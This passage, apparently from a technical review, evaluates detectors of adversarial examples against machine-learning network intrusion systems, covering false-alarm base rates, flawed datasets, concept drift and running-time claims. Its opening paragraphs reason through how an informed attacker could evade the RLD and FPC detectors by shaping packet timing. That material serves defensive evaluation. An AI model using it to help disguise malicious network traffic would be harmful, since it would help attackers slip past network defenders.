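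Bunzel and Siwakoti also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. RLD gives an informed attacker a fairly clear target, because reducing the timing error lowers both the total error and timing's share of it. In the worked example, the altered scan had errors of 1.0 in the timing columns and 0.5 elsewhere. Reducing the timing error to 0.4 would lower the total from 1.5 to 0.9 and timing's share from 67% to 44%, which would put both below their thresholds. FPC adds a second autoencoder that the attacker would have to evade, but if it too scores windows by how badly it reconstructs their timing, the same kind of change should help against it.

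The tests used only one attack, FGSM. An iterative attack, which takes repeated small steps, could find timing that fits the rest of the window more closely. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that iterative attacks may leave different traces, and they recommend combining the two detectors because each has different weaknesses. But both detectors rely on the timing looking wrong, so well-chosen gaps between packets could evade both.

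TANTRA, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* classes as a mimicry attack, already produces gaps much like those of benign traffic, so FPC would have little reason to flag them. RLD also receives packet sizes and ports, and its autoencoder might reconstruct a flood's packets poorly when they arrive at the pace of a web session. But if the resulting errors were in the size and port columns, the timing share would drop, and RLD would score the window as less suspicious.

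## False alarms, test data and running time

Any detector that flags scores above a cut-off, including Bunzel and Siwakoti's, would need a new threshold on a busier network. The burden of false alarms on the defender depends on how rare adversarial examples are, and in most published tests they are about as common as clean traffic.

### One true flag in 520

MANDA caught 95.93% of CW examples on NSL-KDD at a false-positive rate of 5%. If a network carried a million flows a day and 100 of them were adversarial, MANDA would at those rates flag about 96 of the adversarial flows and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only about one flag in 520 would be correct, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need 835 hours to check one day's flags.

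Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If $\pi$ is the share of flows that are adversarial, and TPR and FPR are the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, the odds that a flag is correct are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} .$$

A flag from MANDA multiplies the odds that a flow is adversarial by $95.93/5 \approx 19$, which raises them from 1:9,999 to only about 1:521. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0096%, or about one clean flow in 10,400.

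| False-positive rate | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| 0.0096% | 96 | 50% |

The table overstates the detector's performance because it keeps the detection rate at 95.93% throughout, although a stricter threshold also misses more adversarial examples.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about intrusion detectors. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced the share of real alarms only to 58%, whereas raising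 the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduced it to about 2%.

Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. He relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false.

The figure of 100 adversarial flows is an assumption. If an attacker sent 10,000 altered flows in a day, about one flag in six would be correct. An analyst could also group flags by sender, so that one decision covers many of them. Neither higher volume nor grouping helps much against an attacker who needs only a few connections, for example to run command-and-control traffic.

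### What a balanced test set hides

Wang and colleagues tested MANDA on a mixture that was half adversarial. About 95% of MANDA's flags are correct on that mixture, compared with 0.19% in the example above at the same threshold.

The AUC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common adversarial examples are. It also gives almost no weight to the thresholds a defender could use. False-positive rates below 0.01% make up one ten-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a detector that caught no adversarial examples at those rates could still have an AUC of 0.9999.

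Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured a milder version of this gap in intrusion models. An autoencoder trained on benign traffic had an average AUC of 0.90 across six kinds of attack but detected only 4.6% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zaro attributes this to the many odd but harmless flows in benign traffic. An attack can look stranger than most benign traffic but no stranger than the oddest 1%. A detector that treats strangeness as a sign of tampering is likely to have the same problem.

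Many tests also use too little data to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. Even with no false alarms, a test needs about 31,000 independent clean flows to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0096%. The entire NSL-KDD test set has 22,544 records. Bunzel and Siwakoti's RLD raised 2 false alarms in 39,058 windows, a measured rate below the limit, but its true rate could be about twice the limit.

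### Old traffic and faulty labels

NSL-KDD dates from 2009 and is a cleaned-up version of KDD99, which drew on traffic simulated in 1998. One of its four feature groups describes the content of connections, and a monitor can't compute those features for encrypted traffic. A good result on NSL-KDD shows that a method can work on data with that structure, but it is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on a current network.

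CICIDS2017 is newer and includes encrypted benign traffic, but it covers only 40 hours over five days. Its creators converted the recorded packets into flows with CICFlowMeter, and the results contained many errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated features and packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and faulty labels. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) also reports mislabelled port scans and a basic misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that manages most connections. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), CICFlowMeter also miscalculated some features and misidentified protocols.

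Researchers have since repaired or rewritten the program and run it again on the original packets, producing two corrected datasets, Improved CIC-IDS2017 and LYCOS-IDS2017. Zaro cites work by Lanvin and colleagues showing that the errors substantially change measured performance.

The repaired program still differs from the tools that networks use. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that the program has no standard active timeout, the rule that closes a flow record after a set time even if packets are still arriving. A 30-minute timeout splits a two-hour transfer into four records, but without a timeout the transfer can become a single record with a much longer duration and far more packets, so a threshold set on one kind of record may be wrong for the other.

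Duplicate flows could make a detector look better than it is. Zaro started with 2,099,971 flows from the improved CICIDS2017 and removed 384,774 (18%), nearly all because they were exact copies of other flows. Wang and colleagues used the original dataset, put a random 80% of it in the training set, and don't say whether they removed duplicates first. If they didn't, and a test flow had one exact copy, there was an 80% chance that the copy was in the training data. MANDA's manifold test might then find a neighbour of the right class at distance zero. Altered flows would rarely have such a copy, so the test would separate them from unaltered flows partly because the unaltered ones were duplicates. This is an inference. Some of the advantage would also be real, because live traffic contains repeats too.

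The mix of attacks is another limitation. After Zaro's cleaning, denial-of-service floods made up 94.5% of the attack flows, and only 104 web-attack flows remained. A detection rate averaged over flows from this dataset therefore mainly reflects performance on floods, the attacks most likely to lose their effect when someone disguises them. About one flow in six was an attack, a far higher proportion than in Axelsson's example.

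Altered flows can also contain errors that make them too easy to detect. Zaro checked eight exact relations between features, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. Every clean test flow satisfied all eight. After an attack in feature space, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke a typical relation, depending on the attack and its size, even though Zaro had already rounded whole-number features and kept each minimum below its mean. A simple arithmetic check would have caught most of these flows with no false alarms. Recalculating the dependent features after each step left the attacks about as effective as before, so researchers can remove this flaw without making the test easier for the defender.

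Even results on the same dataset are hard to compare. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that no two studies among the published CICIDS2017 work it examined used the same distribution of classes. The two tests of MANDA also differed, with Wang and colleagues using 2.4 million flows and *NetDiffuser* using a balanced sample of 60,000.

### A threshold set on yesterday's traffic

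A threshold set for 5% false positives gives that rate only while clean traffic stays the same. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists software updates, changes in user behaviour and network reconfiguration as causes of concept drift, the gradual change that makes a trained model outdated. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes that drift can increase both false alarms and missed attacks. If an update to one popular program pushed 1% of a million daily flows over the threshold, the detector would raise 10,000 more false alarms a day.

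A random split hides this effect because the training and test flows come from the same hours, and often from the same session. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) observes that random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and that only the time-ordered split matters for deployment. A defender has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic it will be applied to.

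Zaro measured the difference on the improved CICIDS2017 twice, once with the flows split at random and once with the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic used for training and the latest 30% for testing. Both times, Zaro set the threshold to flag 1% of held-out benign flows from the training period. Random forest and XGBoost, two of the models in the table, each combine many decision trees.

| Intrusion model | False-positive rate: random split | Time-ordered split | Altered attacks detected: random split | Time-ordered split |
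|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.0% | 1.6% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| XGBoost | 1.0% | 1.4% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Convolutional network | 1.0% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 80.3% |

False alarms rose by 40% to 60% within a week of traffic from one test network. If MANDA's false-alarm rate rose by the same proportion, it would go from 5% to between 7% and 8%, or 70,000 to 80,000 false flags a day in the earlier example. This is only an illustration, because Zaro tested intrusion models, not separate detectors. The effect could be much larger over months, and a five-day recording cannot measure it, however the data is split.

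Malware research has had similar problems. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes Transcend, a method that rejects inputs that have drifted too far from a classifier's training data. Later work found that Transcend's original thresholds were badly calibrated.

Attacks also change. Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested whether the models could still detect it. The random forest detected 76.2% of flows from unseen families on average, and a transformer, another type of neural network, detected only 22.8%. For altered attacks from families in the training data, the rates were at least 99.7% and 94.6% respectively. Good results on altered versions of known attacks therefore don't show that a model will detect new ones. MANDA's manifold test might have similar difficulty, since it needs known attacks near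 the flow being tested, but Wang and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

Some of Zaro's results also varied widely with the random choice of training data. In one run, the transformer detected 88.2% of flows from an unseen botnet, and in the other four it detected none. Wang and colleagues publish only one figure for each setting, so readers can't tell how much MANDA's results would vary.

### From 0.26 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds

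Wang and colleagues report that MANDA checks an input in about 0.26 milliseconds, and call it a good candidate for fast online detection. In *NetDiffuser*'s re-test, MANDA took 50 minutes to process 2,000 samples, or 1.5 seconds each, nearly 5,800 times the reported figure.

| | Wang and colleagues | *NetDiffuser* |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel Core i7-8700K | Intel Core i9-13900 |
| Graphics card | GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | RTX A2000 |
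| Time per input | 0.26 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Time for a million flows | 4.3 minutes | 17 days |

At the slower speed, one machine could check only 57,600 flows a day. Hardware probably explains little of the gap, because the re-test used a newer processor, and its graphics card was slower but not thousands of times slower. Neither paper explains the difference, so the possible causes below are inferences.

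One possible explanation is label spreading, which assigns classes to a fixed collection of flows. With 10,000 reference flows, the full similarity matrix has 100 million entries, so software that rebuilds it and repeats the spreading for each new flow would be very slow. The extension by Bengio and colleagues needs only the 10,000 similarities between the new flow and the reference flows. Rebuilding the matrix therefore requires about 10,000 times as many similarity calculations, enough to account for a gap of this size. Neither paper says which method its software used.

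The boundary test could also be responsible for the running time. It runs the intrusion model on many noisy copies of each flow. A graphics card can process all the copies together almost as quickly as one, but if the software handled them one at a time, at 10 milliseconds each, 100 copies would take a second.

The two papers may also have measured different things. *NetDiffuser*'s 50 minutes might include one-off work, such as building the similarity graph and fitting the regression, in which case each further flow would take much less than 1.5 seconds. The 0.26 milliseconds might be an average over a large batch, which would not show how long a single flow waits. Wang and colleagues also give the same approximate time for the manifold test, the boundary test and the two combined, although the combination has to run both.

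Artifact took 3 minutes and 4 seconds in the re-test. *NetDiffuser* doesn't state how many samples that covered, but if it was again 2,000, Artifact took 92 milliseconds per sample, which is still too slow for one machine to check a million flows a day.

### Evidence from working networks

The published tests of MANDA, DLL-IDS, NIDS-Defend, RLD and FPC all used recorded datasets, and none provides evidence that such a detector has run on a working network. *NetDiffuser*, by Kumar and colleagues, describes deploying adversarial-example detectors as an extra layer of defence as common, but gives no example or citation.

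It is also unclear how many networks have a learned intrusion model for such a detector to protect. Wang and colleagues describe machine-learning intrusion detection as widely deployed, but *NetDiffuser* describes the established tools Snort, Suricata and Zeek as relying mainly on rules or signatures. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites an early paper by Sommer and Paxson, who observed that learned anomaly detection was heavily researched but rarely used in practice. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of sound evaluation.

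Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues report asking network operators whether they have seen adversarial examples or how many false alarms they could accept. Ennaji and colleagues note that few studies of learned intrusion detection include adversarial attacks in their threat models, but this describes researchers' priorities, not operators'.

A defender could fairly easily test the detector on live traffic by letting it score each flow without acting on the result, then counting the flags. If only about 100 flows in a million are adversarial, nearly every flag at a 5% false-positive rate is false, so the defender can estimate that rate from the daily count without any labels. At a rate near 0.0096%, true and false flags would be about equally common, but an analyst could check them all by hand because there would be only about 200 a day.
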